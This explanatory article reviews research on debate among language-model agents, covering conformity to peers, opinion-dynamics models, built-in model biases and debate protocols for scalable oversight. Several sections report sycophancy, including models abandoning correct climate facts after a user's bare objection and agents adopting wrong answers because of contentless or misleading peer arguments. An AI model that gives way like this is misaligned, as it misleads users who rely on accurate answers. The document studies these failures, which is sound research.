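The table sorts the cases by the least information that led to a change.

| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer alone | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
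| Adopted a peer's answer only on seeing the reasoning | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 (2.8%) | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 (32.4%) | | | |

Reconsidering alone produced a net gain of 275 right answers, because agents gave up 45% of their wrong answers but only 24% of their right ones. The changes in the second row produced a net gain of 54 right answers, and those in the third row produced a net loss of 20.

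The researchers call the second row "strict conformity". It makes up 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because an agent that wavers between two answers could keep its first answer in one run and drop it in the next, whatever its peers had written. Altogether, 1,094 answers changed only when the agent saw its peers' answers, and 581 changed only when it reconsidered alone. If peers had no effect, these two numbers would be about equal, so chance could explain up to about half of the 1,094. The true share may be smaller, since in some of the 581 cases the agent may have kept its answer after seeing its peers' answers because one of them agreed with it.

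The wording of the control can also affect how often agents change their answers. On all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The word "reconsider" may suggest that something is wrong. It appeared in all three conditions of the main experiment, so it doesn't favour any of them, but it probably raised the number of changes in each.

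The five GPT-4o agents behaved much the same way on the 105 GPQA Diamond questions on which they disagreed. They changed 39.2% of their answers alone, 46.5% after seeing the others' answers, and 51.1% after seeing the reasoning. The 206 changes made alone included 64 corrections and 58 losses of a correct answer. Of the 319 answers that agents kept when alone, they switched 93 to a peer's answer, with 40 corrections, 26 losses and 27 moves between wrong answers. Corrections also outnumbered losses among these switches on MMLU-Pro, by 54% to 46%, but only that sample was large enough to rule out an even split.

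When they reconsidered MMLU-Pro questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed 47.8%, close to GPT-4o's 46.9%. These similar rates don't show that the two models are equally easy to persuade, because seeing peers' answers made GPT-4o change its answers more often than it did alone and Qwen3-Plus much less often.

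### How much peers' answers and reasons add

A wrong agent can learn the right answer from its peers only if one of them has it. Among the agents that kept a wrong answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right one, and 11% faced a majority that was right. A fair test of whether peers help must leave out agents whose peers could not have helped them, and compare agents with equal support for their first answer. The next table does this for agents that had kept their answers when alone, showing how often right agents adopted a peer's wrong answer and how often wrong agents adopted a peer's right one.

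| Peers sharing the agent's first answer | Right agents lost (answers only) | Wrong agents corrected (answers only) | Right agents lost (with reasoning) | Wrong agents corrected (with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The number of agents supporting an answer had the largest effect on whether others switched to it, but whether the answer was correct also mattered. When each level of support was weighted equally in both groups, 33.1% of wrong agents switched to the right answer after seeing only the answers, and 24.4% of right agents switched to a wrong one. Agents that only counted votes, as in the martingale theorem, would not show this difference.

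Seeing their peers' reasoning raised both rates by 7 to 8 percentage points, to 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents became more willing to change their answers, but no better at judging which answer was right. Correct agents with no supporters did worst, with 96% giving up their answer after reading four peers' explanations.

The extra changes did not improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, individual agents' accuracy rose from 36.9% at the start to 42.2% after they reconsidered alone, 44.5% after they saw one another's answers, and 45.9% after they saw one another's reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start, and 77.35% of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 majorities from wrong to right and 107 from right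 to wrong, and used 57% more text. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the vote when agents join a majority that is already right.

### Empty arguments and plausible ones

To find out what in a peer's message persuades an agent, the researchers kept a wrong answer fixed and varied how a single peer presented it. The peer either gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general remarks that did not address the question (such as that the option fitted the overall context), or gave a plausible but mistaken argument for it. The table shows how often three models adopted the wrong answer in the same 500 cases.

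| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o changed its answer more often when a peer added remarks with no content than when the peer gave only an answer. It seems to have responded to the appearance of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer less often when the remarks were added, as if they had weakened the peer's case. The effect on GPT-4o was smaller in a second version with different messages, where such remarks raised its rate of changing answers by only 2 points over the answer alone.

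All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with an argument about the question, so an agent that follows reasons can still end up wrong. That argument was also the longest message, and its length may have contributed.

The high rates for GPT-4o do not apply to ordinary debates, because the researchers chose the cases from questions on which it had already shown signs of giving way. They also told the model that it had first given the correct answer, which it had done in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 others, its real first answer was the one the peer now recommended, so GPT-4o may have been returning to its own opinion.

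### When a right minority wins

An experiment with invented peers shows how hard it is for a minority to change an agent's answer without giving reasons. The researchers took 250 questions on which GPT-4o had given a wrong answer and kept it when alone, then showed it four peers' answers without reasons. GPT-4o got 5.6% of the questions right when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% when two were right, and 89.2% when three were right. A single right peer therefore added only about 8 percentage points.

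*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports that agents do better when they can argue about a problem step by step. The agents had to work out each character's role in puzzles where everyone is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. Usually three agents first proposed full solutions separately, then discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character. A final vote decided each role, and GPT-5 broke ties.

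The agents' majority vote was correct on 17% of four-character puzzles before the discussion and 69% afterwards. On eight-character puzzles, it rose from 3% to 36%. Before the discussion, the average agent had solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote. That could happen if one strong agent often had the right solution but two weaker ones outvoted it. In that case, much of the gain came from the majority adopting the minority's solution. But Wu and colleagues had no control in which agents went through the characters one at a time without peers, so part of the gain may have come from taking more care over each role, just as reconsidering alone helped GPT-4o.

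An agent's own ability best predicted whether it would leave a wrong majority. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. When they started in a correct majority, all the models ended up right more than 97% of the time. A correct minority's chances of persuading other agents therefore depend heavily on whether those agents can follow its argument.

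Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate how sound each argument was. Agents that acted on highly rated arguments gave the right role as their final answer more than 90% of the time, while most models that did not were right less than 55% of the time. This supports the idea that reasons matter, but part of the link is built into the task, because sound arguments in a logic puzzle lead to the right answer.

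Showing agents one another's confidence, adding a second round of discussion and changing the order of the characters had no clear effect on accuracy. Having the strongest agent in the minority did not measurably improve accuracy either, although such groups agreed less. Groups that began with no majority got about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right than otherwise similar groups. In those groups, an agent with the right answer has no majority to overturn. Larger groups also did better, but Wu and colleagues enlarged them by adding the strongest agent, so that agent's ability may explain the improvement.

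### Arguing without changing position

Recent models can also disagree at length and barely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions about politics and society, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. These questions have no answer key, so the study measures how much the models' answers changed, not their accuracy. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined models from three developers. In each turn, a model replied to a peer, reported how far it agreed with the peer's message, and gave its current answer.

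Qian told the models to be friendly or hostile in some turns and gave no such instruction in others. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A judge model that saw only the text mostly confirmed these reports. Yet the models in two-member debates changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns, and across all groups the last answer matched the first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A transcript can therefore seem to show agents converging or diverging when only their tone has changed.

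The models seldom changed their answers, partly because they often agreed from the start. Without any instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. In turns after a peer had objected, they changed their answers roughly 11% to 22% of the time. Nearly all of these changes came from models that said they now agreed with the objection, while models that still disagreed changed their answers in at most 3% of turns. One model switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, a reading it had not considered.

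Qian also secretly instructed one model in a pair to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other model then reported mild disagreement in 76% of its replies, up from 26%. But it changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates, so opposition for its own sake apparently gave the model little reason to do so.

Token probabilities suggest that a model becomes much more committed to an answer once it has stated it. Before Qwen3.8-27B answered, it gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46%. Once its answer was in the text it was reading, the figure was 93%, and a peer's objection hardly changed it. Objections did reduce its support for the reasons it had given. When both models kept disagreeing, it rated its earlier statement 5.8 out of 7 after reading the objection, compared with 6.7 after reading neutral text of about the same length. Like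 the control without peers, the neutral text showed how the model would have responded if it had simply read more words.

### Objections from a user

A model may also change its answer to agree with its user. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model follows what the user seems to believe rather than the evidence. University College London and UNESCO studied it in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report launched at the COP31 climate summit. Fifteen models judged common misconceptions about climate, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, and then a user disputed their correct answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*.

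*ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*, which is in Russian, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The user first claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, which by itself made no difference to accuracy. The user then objected over several rounds, with growing insistence, and offered counter-arguments. When a model gave way, it was usually after the first objection, in which the user said only that they didn't think the answer was right.

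Changing an answer after that first objection is the clearest sign of sycophancy, because the objection contained no new evidence. The later rounds are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that the researchers also put forward plausible-sounding fabrications, and a model that accepts one may have been deceived by an argument rather than deferring to a person.

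Press reports disagree about how often the mild objection worked. Hindustan Times reported that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed, and TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reported that eight out of ten changed their responses. IBTimes UK reported that eight in ten of the shifts to a wrong answer came at the first objection. Only the IBTimes UK account fits the fall in accuracy. Models that answered about 90% of questions correctly and abandoned eight in ten of those answers would have lost about 72 points, more than twice the reported fall. If the fall was about 33 points, the first objection probably accounts for about 26 of them.

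The user disputed only correct answers, so a model that changed its answer could only lose accuracy. Disputing wrong answers as well would show whether the models change their answers equally often in both cases. Asking the models to answer again without objecting would show how many answers would have changed anyway, although models probably change their answers less on basic climate science than GPT-4o did on questions where its copies disagreed.

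### When deferring is reasonable

Changing an answer because others disagree can be reasonable. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between accepting others' answers as information and going along with a group to meet its expectations. For an unsure agent, the answers of competent peers are evidence even when those peers give no reasons.

Suppose an agent is 75% sure of one of two possible answers, and two peers, each right 70% of the time, both choose the other. If the peers' errors are independent, the odds on the agent's answer become:

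odds = (75/25) × (30/70) × (30/70) ≈ 0.55, or a probability of about 36%

The agent should switch if its two peers answer independently. If they always answer alike, they count as one peer, and the agent's credence in its own answer falls only to 56%, so it should keep that answer. An agent that started 95% sure should keep its answer in either case. How much an agent should defer therefore depends on how sure it is, how reliable its peers are and how independent they are of one another.

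Some of GPT-4o's behaviour fits this account. On questions where at least one of the five agents had the right answer, an agent that kept its answer without seeing the others was right 36% of the time if no peer shared that answer, and 74% of the time if three did. An agent whose answer no peer shared therefore had good reason to doubt it. On the disputed questions, agents that had seen the other answers were right 44.5% of the time, compared with about 42% if they had followed the first-round majority.

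GPT-4o also gave way to its peers much less often on questions it found easier. In a separate test, the researchers took 14,055 cases in which it had first answered correctly, mostly on questions where its copies agreed. They then showed it three peers backing a wrong answer and one backing the right one. It abandoned the right answer in only 5% of cases. On the disputed questions, agents that were initially right and had one peer supporting them had adopted a wrong answer 42% of the time. In the easier test, the agents that gave way had been less confident beforehand than those that didn't, by 1.3 standard deviations.

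Among the disputed questions, however, an agent's confidence barely predicted whether it would change its answer. Agents that adopted a peer's answer had reported an average confidence of 96.7, and agents that never changed had reported 97.4. Among agents that had a right answer and kept it when alone, the number of peers on each side predicted fairly well which ones would abandon it (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). Confidence and other measures unrelated to the peers predicted this no better than chance (0.48). So GPT-4o may defer more on hard questions in general, without being able to tell which of those questions are the ones where its own answer deserves more trust.

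Telling agents to resist the majority did not solve this problem. The researchers instructed agents to change their answers only if they could name a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong. In the fifth of cases where agents were most likely to change, the instruction reduced switches from right to wrong answers by 1.4 points and switches from wrong to right by 2.1 points, with no clear effect on accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of giving in to the majority. But because every agent in that group was already right, anything that discouraged change would have helped.

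An experimenter could separate deference from conformity by varying the reliability, independence and identity of an agent's peers, which should all matter to a reasonable agent. Telling agents at random that their peers had been right 90% or 55% of the time on similar questions would show whether they follow reliable peers more. Four copies of one peer's answer, clearly marked as copies, should sway a reasonable agent no more than one. Using invented identities like those in the climate study, the experimenter could also attribute the same objection to a climate scientist or a sceptic. Asking each agent again in private afterwards would test for social pressure, since an agent that had treated its peers' answers as evidence would have no reason to return to its first answer.

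## Where groups of agents settle, and whether their starting views matter

After a few rounds of discussion, most groups of agents settle on a shared view. If they reached it by combining what each agent knew, it should depend on the evidence and opinions they started with. But if copies of a language model reach the same view whatever their starting opinions and evidence, their agreement mainly reflects the model. Simple mathematical models of how groups reach agreement, developed long before language models, help to distinguish these two cases.

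### Two models of averaging

In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each agent replaces its opinion each round with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of its neighbours, the agents whose messages it reads. The weights add up to 1 and don't change between rounds.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol start with credences of 90%, 80% and 10%. Bob reads both Alice and Carol, but they read only Bob. Each gives half the weight to their own view and splits the rest equally among those they read. After one round, Bob's credence is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 65%.

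In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents also stay partly attached to their first view:

new opinion = s × (DeGroot average) + (1 − s) × starting opinion

Here *s* is how open the agent is to influence. The table follows the same three agents under both models, with *s* = 0.5 for the second.

| Round | DeGroot: Alice | Bob | Carol | Friedkin–Johnsen: Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
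| Start | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 85% | 65% | 45% | 87.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 55% | 85% | 72.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 70% | 65% | 60% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 30.6% |
| Eventually | 65% | 65% | 65% | 84.2% | 72.5% | 30.8% |

In the DeGroot model, the gap between Alice and Carol halves every round. The group settles on 65% instead of the plain average of 60% because Alice and Carol both read Bob, which makes his starting view count twice as much as either of theirs. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the three never agree.

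Neither model allows a credence above 90% or below 10%, the highest and lowest starting values. A weighted average of numbers in that range is also in that range, so credences stay within it every round. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also averages in each agent's starting opinion, which is in the range by definition. For the same reason, two agents who both start at 70% would stay at 70% in either model. Neither can therefore describe the earlier example, in which two such agents pool independent clues and correctly move to 84.5%.

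### Groups that leave the starting range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether real groups stay within the range of their starting answers. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the five most likely of 42 diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy read its own last answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. The researchers ran ten cases three times each with three openly available models.

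With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease moved more than 10 percentage points outside the group's starting range in 77% of runs. In one run on a COVID-19 case, it rose from 60% to 93%. The other two models moved that far in only about a quarter of runs. This contrast depends on the 10-point threshold, which Pokharel and Dantu chose by hand. With a 2-point threshold, each of the three models left the range in about three quarters of runs. Small departures are unsurprising because stated probabilities vary by chance, and any of the 15 in each run (three agents over five rounds) could fall outside the range.

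To explain the larger departures, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent an anchor, a fixed credence that it moves towards whatever its neighbour writes:

new credence = old + α × (neighbour's − old) + β × (anchor − old)

Suppose three agents all start at 60% and have an anchor at 95%, with β = 0.34, the average estimate for Llama. The agents have no effect on each other because they already agree, but the anchor raises each of them by about 12 points in the first round. After five rounds, all three are at about 91%.

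The estimated pull was about equally strong in all three models, but the anchors were in different places. For the correct disease, Llama's anchors typically lay 33 points outside the starting range, compared with 10 points for the other models.

A rule with this many adjustable numbers will fit the runs used to estimate them, so Pokharel and Dantu also estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and predicted the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average change.

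| Model | Runs more than 10 points outside the range | DeGroot score | Friedkin–Johnsen score | Anchor score | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 57% |

The anchor rule predicted Llama's changes moderately well but did not help predict the others' changes. One case accounts for almost all of gpt-oss's very low score. Without it, the score would be about 0, still worse than the averaging models.

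These scores measure how well the rule predicts the next step, and there is weaker evidence that it predicts the end point. In 74% of Llama's runs, the final credences fell within the range of the anchors, but the researchers had estimated those anchors from the same runs. For one Llama case, they also simulated whole debates from the opening answers alone. The simulated probabilities were close to the real ones (a score of at least 0.98), but a high score is easy to get when most of the 42 diseases stay near zero. The predicted changes from round to round scored only −0.12.

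Llama moved the most and was the least accurate, so a strong pull does not necessarily lead towards the truth. Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as the model's internal belief, but acknowledge that they inferred it from stated probabilities without examining the model's internals.

### Telling a built-in view from pooled evidence

Agents may have used one another's evidence even if an anchor lies outside their starting range. In the two-clue example, the anchor rule can explain the rise only if both agents have anchors of 84.5% or more, because the rule's other term only moves their views closer together. Pokharel and Dantu's agents had all read the same symptoms, so they had no private evidence to pool, though one copy might still have noticed a connection that another had missed.

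An experimenter could separate the two explanations by controlling which evidence the agents see. Agents that pool evidence properly should rise above 70% only if their clues are independent, while a built-in view would pull them just as strongly if they had read the same clue. The experimenter could also give the agents clues against the claim. Two agents who start at 30% because of independent clues should fall to 15.5% if they pool the evidence properly, but a built-in view at 95% would pull them up.

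Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these influences statistically. Pairs of agents discussed 12 statements, including that vaccinations are necessary for public health and that pizza is better than sushi. The researchers assigned each agent a starting opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). After every exchange, they asked each agent about both the statement and its negation, because an agent that tends to agree with anything will accept both, whereas one with a settled view should accept only one.

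In five of the six models, the two agents' opinions moved closer together, usually after a single exchange and towards a point that depended on the topic. For most models, the pull towards this point influenced an agent more than the other agent's opinion did. The point largely matched the answer the model gave when asked alone.

Brockers and colleagues then trained versions of one model on Telegram messages expressing different attitudes to climate change, some far from the scientific consensus. The agents' final positions shifted toward the views in their training messages. Two agents trained on the same misinformation could therefore converge on it quickly, and their convergence would show only what they had been trained to write.

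### The topic matters more than the starting opinions

Larger groups also settle on opinions that the DeGroot model does not predict. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (ICASSP 2026), Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchange messages for 80 rounds on topics including bitcoin, euthanasia and remote work. In the main experiments, the prompts told each agent to start for, neutral or against, and to give its own previous opinion 60% or 80% of the weight. Another model then scored how favourable each message was, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

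The agents usually nearly agreed, with an average standard deviation of 0.083 between their final scores. Leaving the weights out of the prompts about doubled the deviation to 0.165, so part of the agreement came from the instructions.

The weights in the DeGroot model determine how many rounds a group's disagreement should take to halve (one round for Alice, Bob and Carol), and the real groups took about as long as predicted. But the model's predictions of where the groups would end up were typically off by 0.32. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the end points into for, neutral and against, the model predicted the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

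That failure alone doesn't show that starting opinions are unimportant, because the randomly assigned positions of twenty agents usually average out near the middle, so the DeGroot model predicts much the same end point for most groups. A better test is a further 150 runs on bitcoin and veganism, in which a large majority started on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups tended to move towards a favourable view.

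Starting opinions therefore had some effect, but a majority was more likely to hold if the model already favoured its side. The same could happen with disputed scientific questions. If most agents in a group start out favouring a laboratory origin for COVID-19 and the group ends up favouring a natural one, better arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have reverted to the model's usual answer. Rerunning the debate with most agents starting in favour of a natural origin would help to show which.

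### Similar wording and shared credence

Some reports of convergence measure only whether the agents' texts become similar. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, debate 362 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One agent played an analyst who relied on evidence and the other an ethicist who focused on values. Reza converted each agent's final position into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

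The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as a strong natural tendency towards consensus, but texts with opposite conclusions can also score highly if they cover the same subject in similar words. "School uniforms reduce bullying" and "School uniforms do not reduce bullying" are an extreme example. Two agents could also both call a claim "probably true" when one is 55% confident in it and the other 95%. A score of 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing how opposed statements on the same topic would score.

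The arguments became less varied after the first round, which suggests that the agents were focusing on the same points. That could happen in a productive disagreement as well as in a consensus.

The moderator also affected the result. In 100 debates between two agents playing contrarians, this time using gpt-oss-20b, similarity varied widely under a neutral moderator. It shifted upwards when Reza told the moderator to build consensus. An experimenter who gives that instruction can't treat the extra agreement as something the agents learned about the topic.

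### A thousand agents and no right answer

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, replaced the topic with two meaningless options, k and z. The group began evenly divided between them. The software repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends" under random names with the option each supported, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The researchers repeatedly swapped the two labels at random so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

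Nine of the ten models closely followed one formula for the probability of choosing the first option:

P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

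Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so *m* = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 chooses that option about 60% of the time, as if it had copied a random member of the group. The expected majority stays about the same, as in Choi and colleagues' theorem when agents only count votes. With β = 3, the agent chooses the option 77% of the time, and a small lead that arose by chance tends to grow.

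Complete agreement requires a majority force of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still strong enough at 1,000, the largest size they tested.

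The evidence is firmer for the smaller groups. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The preprint reports only one complete run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, so the largest figures depend heavily on the formula.

The question in this experiment had no correct answer, so agreement could not be evidence for either option. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so a large group of capable agents may be unanimous because they are able to follow a majority. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models also preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels could not remove the bias.

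However, agents don't always agree when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups to settle on a number when no agent had a reason to prefer one over another. The groups didn't reliably agree, even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups did worse. Choosing one number from many is probably harder than choosing between two letters.

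A lasting split may be equally uninformative. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), some groups of Mistral Large agents stayed divided because most agents already agreed with the majority of their neighbours and so had no reason to switch.

### Majorities and built-in views together

On real questions, agents may follow the majority and also favour one of the answers. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of meaningful options. They added a bias, *h*, to the formula:

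P = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

An agent with *h* = 0.3 in an evenly divided group behaves like an unbiased agent in a group that favours the first option by 65% to 35%. A large enough majority for the other option can outweigh this bias.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out favouring fossil fuels. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", Gemma groups that started evenly split settled on self-identification. But when 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that position. Llama 3.1 8B groups settled on self-identification even when 90% started with biological sex classification.

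Whether starting views matter therefore depends on both the model and the topic. From the measured values of β and *h*, De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a starting majority could persist despite the model's bias on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma, 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. On such topics, temporary members can also decide the outcome. When the researchers expanded a group of 50 with 35 agents that never changed their minds, the group switched sides on the gender question. It kept its new position after the 35 had left, although none of the remaining agents remembered them.

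Individual agents' preferences do not always predict what a group of them will settle on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups whose members met in pairs, each chose one of two words, and earned points if their choices matched. The simulated agents chose with probabilities that the researchers had measured in real models. For "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical preferences, but groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two settled on "his". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

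Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Getting the same answer each time a large debate is repeated does not by itself show that the answer is reliable, because these groups were just as consistent about a choice with no right answer.

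## Protocols meant to make agreement more informative

Because groups of agents can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, several researchers have changed the rules of debate. Their protocols record what changed each agent's mind, have agents look for the source of their disagreement, or restrict what agents may cite and when they may stop. Such a protocol makes agreement more informative only if it increases agreement on true answers relative to agreement on false ones, and bringing the agents' final positions closer together does not ensure that.

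### Recording which arguments move an agent

The software in *Belief Engine* scores the arguments an agent reads and sets the agent's stance, and the agent's language model writes speeches to match. Each agent starts with a set of arguments for its side. Every argument has a strength between 0 and 1, and one in favour of the proposition multiplies the agent's odds by

1 + strength × weight

and an argument against it divides the odds by the same amount. The researchers set one weight for the opening arguments, called anchoring, and another for later arguments, called uptake.

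Suppose an agent has an anchoring of 0.5 and starts with four arguments for a proposition, each with a strength of 0.8. Each argument multiplies the agent's odds by 1.4, so it starts with a credence of 79%. It then reads five equally strong arguments against the proposition. Its credence falls to 49% if its uptake is 0.4, but only to 72% if its uptake is 0.1.

If two arguments on the same side are very similar, only the stronger one counts. This stops an opponent from gaining by repetition, but two arguments from the same study could still both count if they are worded differently.

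The main comparison covered 150 debates, ten per method on each of five topics. In each debate, two agents started at +0.75 and −0.75 on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour), a gap of 1.5, and exchanged messages for 15 rounds. The judge model that scored the final positions wasn't shown which method had produced the texts. The average final gap was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 for agents that only reconsidered their stance after each message, and 1.02 for agents that also looked up stored arguments.

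These gaps do not measure accuracy, because the comparison did not score the agents against correct answers. The researchers could also have produced a different gap by changing the weights. In a separate test on compulsory voting, raising GPT-4o mini's uptake from 0.2 to 1.0 moved its final stance from +0.81 to −0.49. The researchers acknowledge that changes in stance "largely reflect that rule by design".

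The rule guarantees that both agents reach the same odds if they have the same arguments, score them alike and give early and late arguments equal weight. This holds whether or not the arguments are true, because one of the two scoring methods imitates people's ratings of argument quality and the other uses a language model's judgement.

The researchers also applied the rule to 2,495 records of people who privately gave their opinions before and after an online discussion. Of these, 1,379 did not change their opinion, 542 moved toward the arguments they had received, and 400 moved the other way. The rule had a typical error of 0.466 on the same scale from −1 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody would change. It did much better on the 542 people who followed the arguments (0.395, compared with 0.718), but the researchers could identify them only after seeing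 their final opinions.

The record is more useful for finding out what an agreement depends on. An experimenter can delete one argument and recalculate both agents' stances. Rootclaim did something similar when it calculated that Alexander's numbers would favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19 without the market evidence. If recalculating shows that two agents agree only because both accept one argument, an observer knows which argument to check.

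### Looking for the source of a disagreement

A disagreement may depend on a single crux, such as a disputed premise or step in the reasoning. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents look for the crux together, an idea they took from human mediation. Two agents first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies a crux, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

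The tests used 620 questions from three expert-level exams. On each question, one agent started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions the judge answered correctly, averaged over the exams and two weak judges. For comparison, the last row shows how often the better agent's first answer was right.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
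|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Assigned-side debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate cases, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Joint search for the crux | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better agent's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The joint search beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. A judge who tossed a coin between the two agents' answers would have scored 50%. Reading two separate cases was a stronger baseline, and the joint search beat it with only one of the two pairs. Trusting the better agent would have worked slightly better on average than any of these methods, but a judge would have to know which agent was better.

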